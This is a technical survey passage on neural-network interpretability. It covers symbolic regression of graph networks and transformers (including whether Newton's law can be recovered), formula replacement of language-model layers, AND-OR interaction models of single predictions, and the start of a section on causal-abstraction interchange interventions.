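Cranmer and colleagues recorded the most variable number in the messages for 5,000 pairs of particles and searched for formulas with Eureqa, an older program similar to PySR. These are the candidates it returned, except the very simplest, with scores calculated from the published errors.

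| Complexity | Formula | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −7.32Δ*y*/*r* | 1,521 | 0.02 |
| 8 | −184Δ*y*/*r*² | 914 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −142*m₂*Δ*y*/*r*³ | 160 | 0.44 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152*m₂*Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 131 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (31.6Δ*x* − 152*m₂*Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 69 | 0.32 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δ*x* − 154*m₂*Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 42 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9*m₂*Δ*x* − 154*m₂*Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
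| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3*m₂*Δ*x* − 153*m₂*Δ*y*)/*r*³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The formula at complexity 20 is the expected law plus a small extra term. If the second particle is directly above the first, Δ*x* is zero and Δ*y* equals *r*, so the main term becomes −154*m₂*/*r*², and doubling the distance divides it by four.

The score, however, is slightly better for the formula at complexity 12. That formula depends correctly on mass and distance but omits horizontal separation, and its error is almost nine times as large. Someone who did not know the law would need to look at the whole list, not just the recommended formula. For a force proportional to 1/*r*, the score is clearly better for the complete law.

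The researchers also made the search easier by supplying Δ*x*, Δ*y* and *r* instead of raw coordinates, so the program did not have to discover that distance matters, and people named the result "force". But the formula describes a particular part of the network and can replace that part while the rest runs as before. This makes it more faithful to the network than a surrogate fitted only to the whole network's outputs, though it does not show how the neurons inside the message function compute their result.

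### Why separate parts are easier to search

If the message function and the node function each have *N* candidate formulas, a direct search has to test all *N*² pairs. Once a trained network supplies the inputs and outputs of each function, the search can fit each function separately and test only 2*N* candidates.

Cranmer and colleagues give an example with a billion candidates for each of two functions. A computer that tested a million candidates per second would take about 32,000 years to test all 10¹⁸ pairs, but 33 minutes to test the two lists separately. Evolutionary search doesn't test every candidate, so these times only illustrate the difference. Eureqa failed when the researchers gave it raw data from six particles. One of its formulas for a particle's acceleration divided another particle's position by a third particle's and fitted the data badly.

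The method also works on real observations. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a graph network on 30 years of NASA data for 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network had to estimate the bodies' masses during training. PySR then recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the message function. After the researchers used this law to re-estimate the masses, it predicted the orbits much more accurately than the network had.

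### A formula for dark matter

All these laws were known in advance, but Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known formula. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to use a halo's mass and its neighbours to predict how much denser than average the surrounding matter is. The data came from a simulation of the universe with 215,854 halos.

The graph network could use 100 numbers per message, but the size penalty left only one that varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on the message function and node function gave this formula for the excess density δ of halo *i*:

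$$\delta_i = a + \frac{S_i}{b + c\,M_i} \qquad S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{M_j + d}{(h\, r_{ij})^{k} + g}$$

*M* is a halo's mass, *rᵢⱼ* is the distance between two halos, *Sᵢ* is a sum over the halo's neighbours, and *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *g*, *h* and *k* are constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-made formula and 0.421 for always predicting the same value.

The two formulas are more similar than they look. The hand-made one sums the mass of all halos within 20 units of distance. In the new formula, the fitted exponent *k* is about 20, so doubling the distance multiplies the distance term by more than a million. A neighbour's contribution is therefore almost constant up to a certain distance and almost zero beyond it. Some of the improvement may come from fitting this distance to the data instead of fixing it at 20 units, as the researchers did in the hand-made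 formula.

They next removed the densest fifth of the halos from the data and repeated the whole procedure. It produced the same formula with slightly different constants.

| | Error on halos like those in training | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on halos like those in the network's training data, but much more accurate on the densest halos. On the densest halos, the average error was 0.142 for the network and 0.089 for the formula, so their predictions differed by at least 0.053 on average and cannot have matched closely. Cranmer and colleagues had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data, so the final formula partly models the halos, not only the network.

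### Pruned messages and ten data points

In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) present software that applies PySR to any part of a network and can then run the network with formulas replacing that part. They repeated the force experiments in two dimensions with a new way of keeping messages small. During training, they gradually removed the numbers that varied least, until each message had two left. For all four forces, both remaining numbers had formulas of the right form, though a few contained a small extra constant or lacked one direction.

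Tan and colleagues present pruning as a way to avoid needing to know the right message size beforehand. But the procedure they describe stops when the message size reaches the number of dimensions in the system, so that number must still be known in advance.

The mass *m₁* was missing from their gravity-like formulas, as it was in 2020. They explain that the message function can compute either forces or accelerations, because the division by *m₁* can happen in either part of the network. Both versions give the same predictions, so training does not favour the one physicists use.

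Tan and colleagues trained networks on only ten data points each to model heat spreading along a rod, a vibrating string and a spring with friction. A differential equation describes how each system changes, and its solution is a formula for the temperature or position itself. During training, the researchers penalised the networks for violating the relevant equation as well as for fitting the data poorly. They then ran each network on 5,000 new inputs and gave the results to PySR.

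| System | True solution | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142*x*) · exp(−1.974*t*) | sin(3.144*x*) · exp(−1.981*t*) |
| String | sin(3.142*x*) · cos(2.105*t*) | sin(3.147*x*) · cos(2.105*t*) |
| Spring | 1.005 · exp(−2*t*) · cos(19.90*t* − 0.10) | exp(−2.000*t*) · cos(19.625*t*) |

The formulas for heat and the string are almost exact. The spring formula lacks the small shift of 0.10, and its slightly low frequency partly compensates for this. The researchers supplied each differential equation, leaving at most one constant unknown. The network then solved the equation numerically, and PySR expressed the solution as a formula. The results therefore do not show that ten points are enough to discover a law.

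### Lorenz equations that outperformed their network

The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. Three numbers change according to

$$\dot x = \sigma(y - x) \qquad \dot y = x(\rho - z) - y \qquad \dot z = xy - \beta z$$

where a dot means a rate of change. Tan and colleagues simulated one long trajectory and disguised it by turning the three numbers at each moment into ten random mixtures of them. A network had to predict how fast the ten numbers were changing. Its first layer compressed them to three, a small MLP predicted the rates of change of those three, and a final layer converted the rates back to ten.

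PySR then replaced the MLP with three equations, whose solutions trace the two-lobed shape the Lorenz system is known for. The equations use three coordinates that the network learned, each a weighted sum of the ten inputs. They aren't the Lorenz equations rewritten in those coordinates, because that rewriting would produce products of at most two variables, and two of the recovered equations contain products of three.

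On a later stretch of the training trajectory, the network had an average squared error of 8.2 and the equations had one of 15.7. Both are far below the variance of the data, 8,631. But over 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the equations had a much lower error than the network. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had fitted one trajectory with a collection of local rules.

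The equations did better than the network on the new trajectories because they disagreed with it there. For a physicist who wants to find the system's law, matching the network is therefore useful only for getting a first draft of the equations. But the equations don't show how the network fails, and neither does a MIPS program that is right where its network is wrong. If the network did learn a patchwork, the three smooth equations would not reveal it.

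The gain in accuracy also depends on whether the subject follows a short law. The Lorenz system has short equations, so a search that favours short formulas tends to remove the network's errors and keep what is right. Where no short law exists, favouring short formulas removes true detail, as it did when a weighted sum approximated the network for insurance costs.

### Formulas in place of language-model layers

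Tan and colleagues also fitted equations to a language model's answers to arithmetic problems. Separately, they used formulas to make a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, faster. The MLP in each of the model's 28 layers takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536, far too many for symbolic regression. They therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to compress the input to 32 numbers and the output to eight. PySR then found eight formulas that predict the compressed output from the compressed input.

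They measured the damage by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model scored 10.79 on the test text. The table shows how much the perplexity rose with formulas, with compression around the original MLPs, and with the MLPs skipped.

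| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression alone | MLPs skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

Tan and colleagues write in one place that formulas and compression alone reduce performance by nearly the same amount at most settings, so compression is what limits the method, but elsewhere that formulas are clearly better. In their results, the reductions are nearly the same for up to three layers, but formulas are clearly better from four layers on. One possible reason is that the original MLPs were not trained on compressed inputs and perform badly on them, whereas PySR fitted the formulas to such inputs.

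For a single layer, the formulas should be judged against skipping the MLP. Skipping it raises perplexity by 0.565, while using the formulas raises it by 0.444, so they restore only about a fifth of what the MLP contributes. The small increase mainly shows that the model can do without this MLP. The researchers had ranked the layers by how much replacing each one hurt performance and started with the least important. Replacing the second layer alone raised perplexity by almost 2,000.

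Replacing one layer made the model 2.4% faster, and replacing four made it 9.8% faster. Skipping the MLPs gave almost the same gains. Tan and colleagues report that with one to seven layers replaced, no comparable model was both faster and better at prediction. Their measurements support this only for up to four layers. With five replaced, the model had the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B (14.21) but was 12% slower.

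The formulas do not make the model easier to understand either. Like the exact decision trees, they use readable notation, but the quantities in them mean nothing to a reader. The formulas' variables are unnamed directions in a 1,536-dimensional space, chosen because the data vary along them.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for Newton's law in a transformer and did not find it. They trained a model with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of planetary positions. It predicted the next positions with an R squared above 0.9999, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

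The transformer's output is a position, so there was no force to fit a formula to. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further, on examples of the strength of the force on a planet. They then used PySR to find a formula for its force predictions from the two masses and the distance. The correct formula is proportional to *m₁m₂*/*r*². For five different samples of solar systems, PySR returned five different formulas, all wrong. Two of them were

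$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \qquad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right)$$

In the formula on the left, the force doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR recovered Newton's law from the predictor's output in every sample, so the search itself could find the law.

The transformer may not use the strange formulas as laws. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the force predictions are irregular, the best short formula may fit them poorly and vary from sample to sample. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that they followed five other laws. Vafa and colleagues cautiously write that the transformer behaves "as if" it constructs a different law for each sample.

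The test may also have been unfair. The force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but the transformer could not work out that mass from the positions because the orbit hardly depends on it. To address this, Vafa and colleagues included the true force at two moments of every test orbit in the additional training. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The recovered formula was still wrong, with a force proportional to *m₁*/*eʳ*.

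### What the architecture contributes

A network can predict an orbit without computing forces. Given a long stretch of the orbit, it can fit an ellipse and extend it. Kepler likewise described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that small changes to a transformer determine whether it learns the ellipse or the forces.

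The first change was to the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token, so the transformer began training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained model, the best linear readout of position from the tokens had an R squared of only 0.86, and points on a circle became a blurred cloud. They argue that the transformer could not compute a force from distances this inaccurate, though they acknowledge that it might store positions in a nonlinear form. Since it predicted orbits almost perfectly, it probably had better information about position than the linear readout suggests.

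Liu and colleagues used plain numbers for the coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well, because small errors build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions. Adding noise to the positions during training solved that problem, and plain numbers then gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data tested.

The other change was to limit how far back the transformer could look. If the time step Δ*t* is short, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two and the current acceleration *a*:

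$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

With a long history of positions available, the transformers fitted ellipses. When Liu and colleagues restricted them to the most recent positions, representations of the force appeared inside them. An ellipse with the sun at one focus has three unknowns (size, elongation and direction), and each position supplies one equation for them. Two positions are therefore too few to find the ellipse by geometry, but they are enough to continue the orbit if the network can compute the acceleration.

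The graph networks had much more physics built in than the transformer of Vafa and colleagues. Their architecture assumes that effects act between pairs of bodies and add up. Lemos and colleagues also built in Newton's second law, by dividing the summed messages by a mass, and his third, by making the forces between two bodies equal and opposite. The training targets also differed, so the contrast between the two results is not due to architecture alone. The graph networks learned to predict accelerations, which are forces divided by mass, so they only had to divide a known total among pairs of bodies. The transformer learned to predict positions and was adapted to forces afterwards.

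Even so, a network's structure affects whether a short equation can be found in it, as the graph networks with 100-number messages show. Lemos and colleagues accept that no method can discover a theory without some assumptions of this kind. When the law is unknown, researchers must guess which assumptions are right. Of the examples here, only the dark-matter study tested such a guess, because in all the others the researchers already knew the correct equation.

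## AND-OR models of single predictions

Image classifiers and language models are too large for the methods that turned small networks into short programs. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describes such networks one prediction at a time. For each input, the group builds a local surrogate, a sum of terms that record which parts of the input matter together. An early paper from the group, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), presents these terms as "concepts" in a causal graph that explains the network. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) update the theory in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* and test it on language models, image classifiers and a classifier of 3D shapes.

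### Masking every subset

The researchers divide an input into about ten parts, such as words in a prompt or patches of an image. They mask a part by replacing it with a fixed baseline value that should carry no information. Ten parts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the input, because each part is either masked or not. The researchers run the network on every version and record the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class if it is a classifier, or to the next token if it is a language model.

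Let *v*(*T*) be the output when only the parts in *T* are unmasked. The effect of a group of parts *S* is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where |*S*| is the number of parts in the group, also called the order of the effect. The formula starts from the output with the whole group present and takes away what the smaller groups inside it already explain.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, use the phrase "green hand", an old expression for a beginner, as an illustration. Suppose the output measures how strongly a network leans towards the meaning "beginner":

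| Unmasked words | Output | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | | |
| "green" | 1 | 1 − 0 | 1 |
| "hand" | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 3 |

The 3 is an AND term because it contributes to the output only when both words are present. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the calculation in 1963 to measure what a coalition of players achieves beyond what the smaller coalitions within it achieve. Shapley values, a popular way of scoring the importance of inputs, split each AND term equally among its inputs. They would give "green" 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and "hand" 1.5, which hides that "hand" adds nothing on its own.

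### Why the complete sum always matches

The effects of all groups of unmasked parts add up to the network's output. With both words present, the output is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. This holds for any function.

To see why, take a set *T* of unmasked parts and a smaller set *L* inside it. The output *v*(*L*) enters the sum once for every group that contains *L* and lies within *T*. It is added if the group has an even number of parts beyond those in *L*, and subtracted if that number is odd. There are equally many groups of each kind, so *v*(*L*) cancels out. Only *v*(*T*) remains, because the only group within *T* that contains all of *T* is *T* itself.

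The argument would hold even if a random number generator supplied the 1,024 outputs, because the 1,024 effects would still add up to them exactly. The complete sum only rewrites the list of outputs in another notation, so the exact match is not evidence about the network. Li and Zhang, who belong to the group, make this objection themselves, warning that the effects may be "just a mathematical transformation" that makes the sum come out right. The empirical claim is that a small number of the terms is enough.

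### OR terms and the sparse fit

AND terms are a clumsy way to describe interchangeable parts. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a film review with the words "boring" and "disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the output is 0 with neither word and −2 with one or both. The AND effects are then −2 for each word and +2 for the pair, where the +2 corrects for double counting. A single OR term of −2, applied when at least one word is present, describes the same outputs. With ten interchangeable parts, one OR term replaces 1,023 AND terms.

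OR terms alone can also match any outputs exactly. For "green hand", the terms are 4 for "green", 3 for "hand" and −3 for the pair. With only "green" present, its own term and the pair's term both apply, which gives 4 − 3 = 1. The technical note proves that there is only one exact description using AND terms alone and only one using OR terms alone. When the two are mixed, infinitely many descriptions fit, because there are more possible terms than outputs to match. Ten parts, for example, give 2,048 terms but only 1,024 outputs.

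Zhang and colleagues choose the mixture whose effects have the smallest total size:

$$\min \sum_{S} |I^{\text{and}}_S| + |I^{\text{or}}_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |h(T) - v(T)| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } T$$

Here *h* is the output of the AND-OR model. The tolerance ε is 2% of the average difference between the network's outputs for unmasked and fully masked inputs. Minimising absolute values tends to make many effects exactly zero. For "green hand", the AND description has a total size of 4 and the OR description has 10. If ε is zero, no mixture can have a total below 4, because the effects must add up to 4 when both words are present. The search therefore keeps 1, 0 and 3.

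Two studies of language models, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), set up the search slightly differently. They assign half of each output to AND terms and half to OR terms, then shift an adjustable amount from one to the other until the total size is as small as possible.

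The fit favours sparse answers, so some terms will always be zero. Half of the 2,048 terms would be enough to describe even random outputs, but fewer than 100 would not, so the fit's preference for sparsity can't by itself explain a description that short.

### Monotonicity and smoothness

The group has also tried to prove that networks must have few terms. The 2026 proof uses only the average outputs. Let *v̄ₖ* be the network's average output over all versions of the input with exactly *k* of the *n* parts unmasked. The proof assumes two conditions:

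- Monotonicity: *v̄ₖ* rises as *k* increases, so the network becomes more confident on average as it receives more of the input.
- Smoothness: the gain from one more unmasked part changes only gradually, so that |*v̄ₖ₊₂* − 2*v̄ₖ₊₁* + *v̄ₖ*| is at most *C*/*n* for some constant *C*.

In the "green hand" example, the averages are 0, 0.5 and 4. They rise, but the gains of 0.5 and 3.5 differ by 3, so the smoothness condition holds only if *C* is at least 6.

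These averages depend on the effects only through the total for each order. If *Aₖ* is the sum of all AND effects of order *k*, then

$$\bar v_m = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} A_k$$

The fraction is the probability that all *k* parts of a given group are unmasked when *m* parts are unmasked. OR terms also have order totals. A smoothly rising series of averages limits how large the order totals need to be.

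Let *M* be the sum of these totals, ignoring their signs. Effects of the same order can partly cancel, so the sizes of the individual effects may add up to more than *M*. If η is the ratio of *M* to that larger sum, the sizes add up to *M*/η. The number of effects larger than ε is then at most

$$\frac{M}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

If the outputs run from 0 for the fully masked input to 1 for the complete input, and no order total is negative, then *M* is 1. With a tolerance of 0.02 and η = 0.376, the average Zhang and colleagues measured for language models, the limit is 133 terms out of 2,048.

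### The missing proof about cancellation

Neither condition keeps η away from zero. For example, a function of ten parts might have an average output that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 because each part adds 0.1. If half of the 252 groups of five parts get an additional AND effect of +1 and the other half get −1, the total for order five is still zero, so none of the averages changes and both conditions still hold. But the function now has 252 more AND terms, each 50 times the tolerance. This lowers η to 1/253 and raises the limit to 12,650 terms, far more than the 2,048 that exist.

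Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived how η is distributed, but they did measure it. It was above 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs to language models and for 86.9% of inputs to image classifiers, where it averaged 0.247. When η is 0.1, the limit in the simple case above is 500 terms.

Measuring η requires the individual effects, and anyone who has these can count the large ones directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why there are few terms than for predicting that there will be few. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that an earlier version of the theory guaranteed sparsity without computing the effects, but their bound also contains a cancellation factor that they did not derive.

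The 2023 proof required monotonicity, no effects above a certain order, and no steep fall in the average output when parts of the input are masked. The researchers tested it on three language models, using passages from a reading-comprehension dataset and masking ten words in each.

| Model | Sentences with rising averages | Terms in these sentences | Terms in the others | Upper bound on terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
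| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The counts are averages, out of 1,024 possible AND terms. Sentences that violated the monotonicity condition had more terms, but still few, so the condition is not necessary for sparsity. The percentages exclude sentences that Ren and colleagues discarded, either because masking the ten words made little difference to the output or because the model predicted a word such as "the".

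They also describe functions that are not sparse. One outputs 1 when the number of unmasked parts is odd and −1 when it is even. Every AND effect is then nonzero, and its size doubles with each additional part, reaching 1,024 for all ten parts. They trained a small network to tell whether a string of ten digits had an odd number of 1s, and its output fell much more steeply under masking than the language models' outputs did. A two-state automaton can do this task, so even a simple function can have an enormous AND model.

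### Results from 2026

Zhang and colleagues fitted AND-OR models to four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, to language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights on 100 sentences, and to PointNet, a network that classifies 3D shapes, on 100 motorbikes. They counted a term as salient if its size exceeded the tolerance. The average number of salient terms per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across networks, out of a possible 2,048 (1,024 for the motorbikes, which had nine parts). Larger networks did not consistently have more or fewer salient terms.

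The researchers then kept only the 100 largest terms for each input and added a constant to make up for the rest. Across all masked versions, these shortened models matched the networks' outputs with an R squared of 0.997 (± 0.002 across networks), so the typical error was about 5% of the spread in the outputs. This is good evidence that the networks respond to masking in a regular way, because an arbitrary list of 1,024 numbers would not shrink to 100 terms with so little loss.

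However, 0.997 is the fidelity of 100 terms, which is more than the average number of salient terms for any of the networks (10 to 79). The figure also does not show how much the interactions contribute. If a plain weighted sum of ten parts, which has ten terms and no interactions, already scored 0.95, for example, the other 90 terms would be making small corrections. A sum of 79 terms is also long for an explanation of a single prediction. REM-D's sets of about a hundred rules were hard to read too, but each set covered all the patients.

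### Terms that recur

Li and Zhang reasoned that if the effects were only an arithmetical trick, the same terms would not recur across inputs and networks. They tested this on small networks for images, tables and 3D shapes. When a term was salient for several inputs of the same class, it usually pushed the output in the same direction. On average, more than 80% of cases went in the more common direction, compared with 50% for an even split. Two networks trained for the same task shared 50 to 95% of their salient terms, with the highest overlap for the largest effects. Randomly chosen sets of the same size shared less than 5%.

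They also trained networks on data with wrong labels or added noise. The sum still matched these networks exactly, as it must, but fewer terms recurred and their directions were less consistent. Recurrence therefore measures something about the network that the exact match does not.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured recurrence with a dictionary of the 100 terms most often salient. For 50 faces with glasses, each divided into nine parts such as the nose and the left eye, the dictionary covered 83.0% of an average face's salient terms. The dictionary for the motorbikes covered 68.7%. They appear to have built each dictionary from the same inputs they tested it on, so coverage of new faces could be lower. Nine parts allow only about a thousand terms, but 100 chosen at random would cover just a tenth or so of the salient ones.

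They also compared two pairs of language models: Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. A term counted as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. The overlap was highest for single words and pairs of words. The comparison used only next tokens to which both models gave the highest probability, so it leaves out cases where the models disagree. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) found that a different extraction method gave terms that were sparser and carried over between networks better than the original AND terms.

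These tests show that the terms are not mostly noise. They are weaker evidence that the networks themselves compute in terms of AND and OR. The effects follow from the outputs by a fixed calculation, so two networks that respond similarly to masking will have similar effects. The two networks would also look similar in many other notations.

### Why high-order terms generalise poorly

Zhang and colleagues tested which terms reflect patterns that hold beyond the training data. They split a set of training images in half, trained a VGG-16 image classifier on each half, and called an effect generalisable if both networks had it. More than 70% of the total effect of single parts was generalisable, compared with only 32.75% for combinations of six parts. The generalisable share was 42.7% for positive effects overall and 31.6% for negative ones.

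During training, the network at first strengthened low-order effects and weakened medium- and high-order ones. When it later began to overfit (to learn details that help only on the training images), the medium- and high-order effects grew again. This suggests that interactions among many parts are often memorised peculiarities of the training set.

The formula itself may cause part of the decline. An order-six AND effect adds and subtracts 64 outputs, while a single-part effect uses only two. If two networks differ by small, independent amounts on every masked image, the differences disturb an order-six effect almost six times as much as a single-part effect. The tolerance in the fit removes some of this noise, but probably not all. Two networks can also agree and both be wrong. If both halves of the data contain the same misleading background, both networks can learn it, and the effect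 will count as generalisable.

### Other notations for the same outputs

Kang (2024), working outside Zhang's group, studied the same calculation in *Learning to Understand* under its mathematical name, the Möbius transform. Kang reports that many real-world functions have few nonzero effects, mostly of low order. With the same number of terms, a sparse sum of these effects matched the original function up to twice as well as Shapley values or a related score. These findings support the group's main empirical claim.

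*SPEX* (2025) also describes the outputs of language models on masked inputs with a small number of terms, but uses a Fourier transform. Each Fourier term belongs to a group of parts, and its sign depends on whether the number of masked parts in the group is even or odd. The odd-or-even function that needs 1,023 AND terms is a single Fourier term, while an AND of ten parts needs all 1,024 Fourier terms. Functions in which parts interact only in small groups can be compact in both notations, so a short AND-OR model does not rule out a short model made of different symbols.

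Zhang and colleagues accept that AND-OR terms are "not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned. The group uses "faithfulness" to mean fidelity on masked inputs. They say the terms belong to the whole network rather than to particular neurons.

The group proposes using AND-OR models for "communicative learning", in which people would inspect a network's terms and correct the wrong ones directly. But an AND-OR model does not show which weights produce a term, so someone who finds a wrong term still has to work out how to change it.

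### Who chooses the parts

An AND-OR model can only contain terms for the parts of the input that someone chose to mask. For the language models in the 2026 experiments, the researchers selected meaningful words and phrases by hand. For photographs, they divided an early layer's activations into a grid of 25 blocks, masked only the ten with the highest average activation, and always left the other 15 present. If the network depends heavily on one of those 15, the AND-OR model can have near-perfect fidelity without containing a term for it.

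The 2023 experiments on language models excluded stop words, which are common words that text-processing software often ignores. The standard list they used includes "not", so none of the terms could show how a model combines "not" with the word after it.

The researchers limit the number of parts because each additional part doubles the number of times the network must be run. Using all 25 blocks would take about 34 million runs for each photograph. Fewer runs can be enough if few terms are nonzero. Under certain assumptions, Kang's algorithm finds *K* nonzero terms for an input with *n* parts in a number of runs roughly proportional to *K* times *n*. For 50 terms and 100 parts, that is on the order of thousands of runs instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

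Ren and colleagues varied the size of the parts in images of handwritten digits. The effects remained sparse when they enlarged the regions from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7. This is evidence that sparsity does not depend on one particular division of the image, though the terms can still change when the parts do.

### What replaces a masked part

Most masked versions differ greatly from real inputs. With ten parts, only 11 of the 1,024 versions have at most one part masked, while 672 have four to six masked. The R squared of 0.997 therefore mostly measures how closely the model fits the network's outputs when about half of the chosen parts are missing. The full AND-OR model, before the researchers cut it to 100 terms, has a stronger guarantee, because its error stays within the tolerance on every version, including the original input.

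The effects also depend on the baseline value. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show this in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* with the function *w*(*p* − 2)(*q* − 3) at the input *p* = 3, *q* = 4. They compare the baseline *p* = 2, *q* = 3, which makes both factors zero, with the baseline *p* = *q* = 1.

| Unmasked inputs | Output, baseline (2, 3) | Effect | Output, baseline (1, 1) | Effect |
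|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 2*w* | 2*w* |
| *p* | 0 | 0 | −2*w* | −4*w* |
| *q* | 0 | 0 | −*w* | −3*w* |
| Both | *w* | *w* | *w* | 6*w* |

Both sets of effects describe the same function on the same input and add up to the correct output, *w*. But one consists of a single AND term, while the other has three further terms, including large negative effects for *p* and *q* on their own.

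No formula gives the right baseline for a real network. A black patch can look like a dark object, and a blurred patch keeps some of the original information. Ren and colleagues used ratios, where lower is better, to measure how much of the original effects remained after masking, together with any new effects that masking created.

| Replacement | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
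|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Likely values given the unmasked parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average value was the second-best choice for digits but the worst for photographs, so a reasonable-looking baseline can be a poor one.

The learned baseline did best on both, but the researchers look for the baseline that makes the effects as simple as possible, so a small number of terms is no longer independent evidence that the network is simple. A baseline shared by many inputs cannot be tuned to each of them, so this choice probably does not create sparsity where there is none, but it can still affect which terms appear. The 2026 experiments replace masked parts with a fixed vector, in an early layer for photographs and in place of the word's own representation for text. An effect reported for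 a phrase is therefore the effect of having that phrase instead of that vector.

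## Testing an algorithm against the inside of a language model

An AND-OR model records how a language model's output changes when parts of the prompt are missing, but it doesn't show how the language model computes that output. For example, a language model could decide whether an amount of money lies between two bounds by comparing it with each bound or by measuring its distance from their midpoint. Both procedures always give the same answer, so no set of prompts can show which one the language model uses.

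The procedures differ in their intermediate values, because only the second computes a midpoint. The theory of causal abstraction provides a test based on this difference. Each variable of the algorithm must correspond to a part of the network, and changing that part must affect the network's output in the same way as changing the variable affects the algorithm's.

### Swapping one value

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the test to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with seven billion weights. The prompt gave two bounds and an amount, and told Alpaca to answer yes only if the amount was between the bounds. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that solve this task perfectly:

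- *Left boundary* first checks whether the amount is above the lower bound, and leaves the upper bound to the final step.
- *Left and right boundary* checks each bound separately and answers yes if both checks succeed.
- *Midpoint distance* finds the midpoint of the bounds and answers yes if the amount is no further from it than half the distance between the bounds.
- *Bracket identity* stores the two bounds as a single unit and compares the amount with them at the end.

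Suppose the bounds are 1.30 and 8.55. The answer is yes for an amount of 3.50 and no for 9.50. One can run an algorithm on 3.50 but replace one of its intermediate values with the corresponding value from the run on 9.50.

| Value replaced | In the run on 3.50 | In the run on 9.50 | New answer for 3.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Below the upper bound? | Yes | No | No |
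| Midpoint | 4.925 | 4.925 | Yes |
| Pair of bounds | 1.30 and 8.55 | 1.30 and 8.55 | Yes |

The same operation on a network is called an interchange intervention. The researchers run Alpaca on the prompt with 9.50 and record its activations at a chosen layer and token. They then run it on the prompt with 3.50, replace some of the activations at the same layer and token with the recorded ones, and let the remaining layers run. If Alpaca's answer changes from yes to no, the activations at the replaced positions may carry the result of the upper-bound check.

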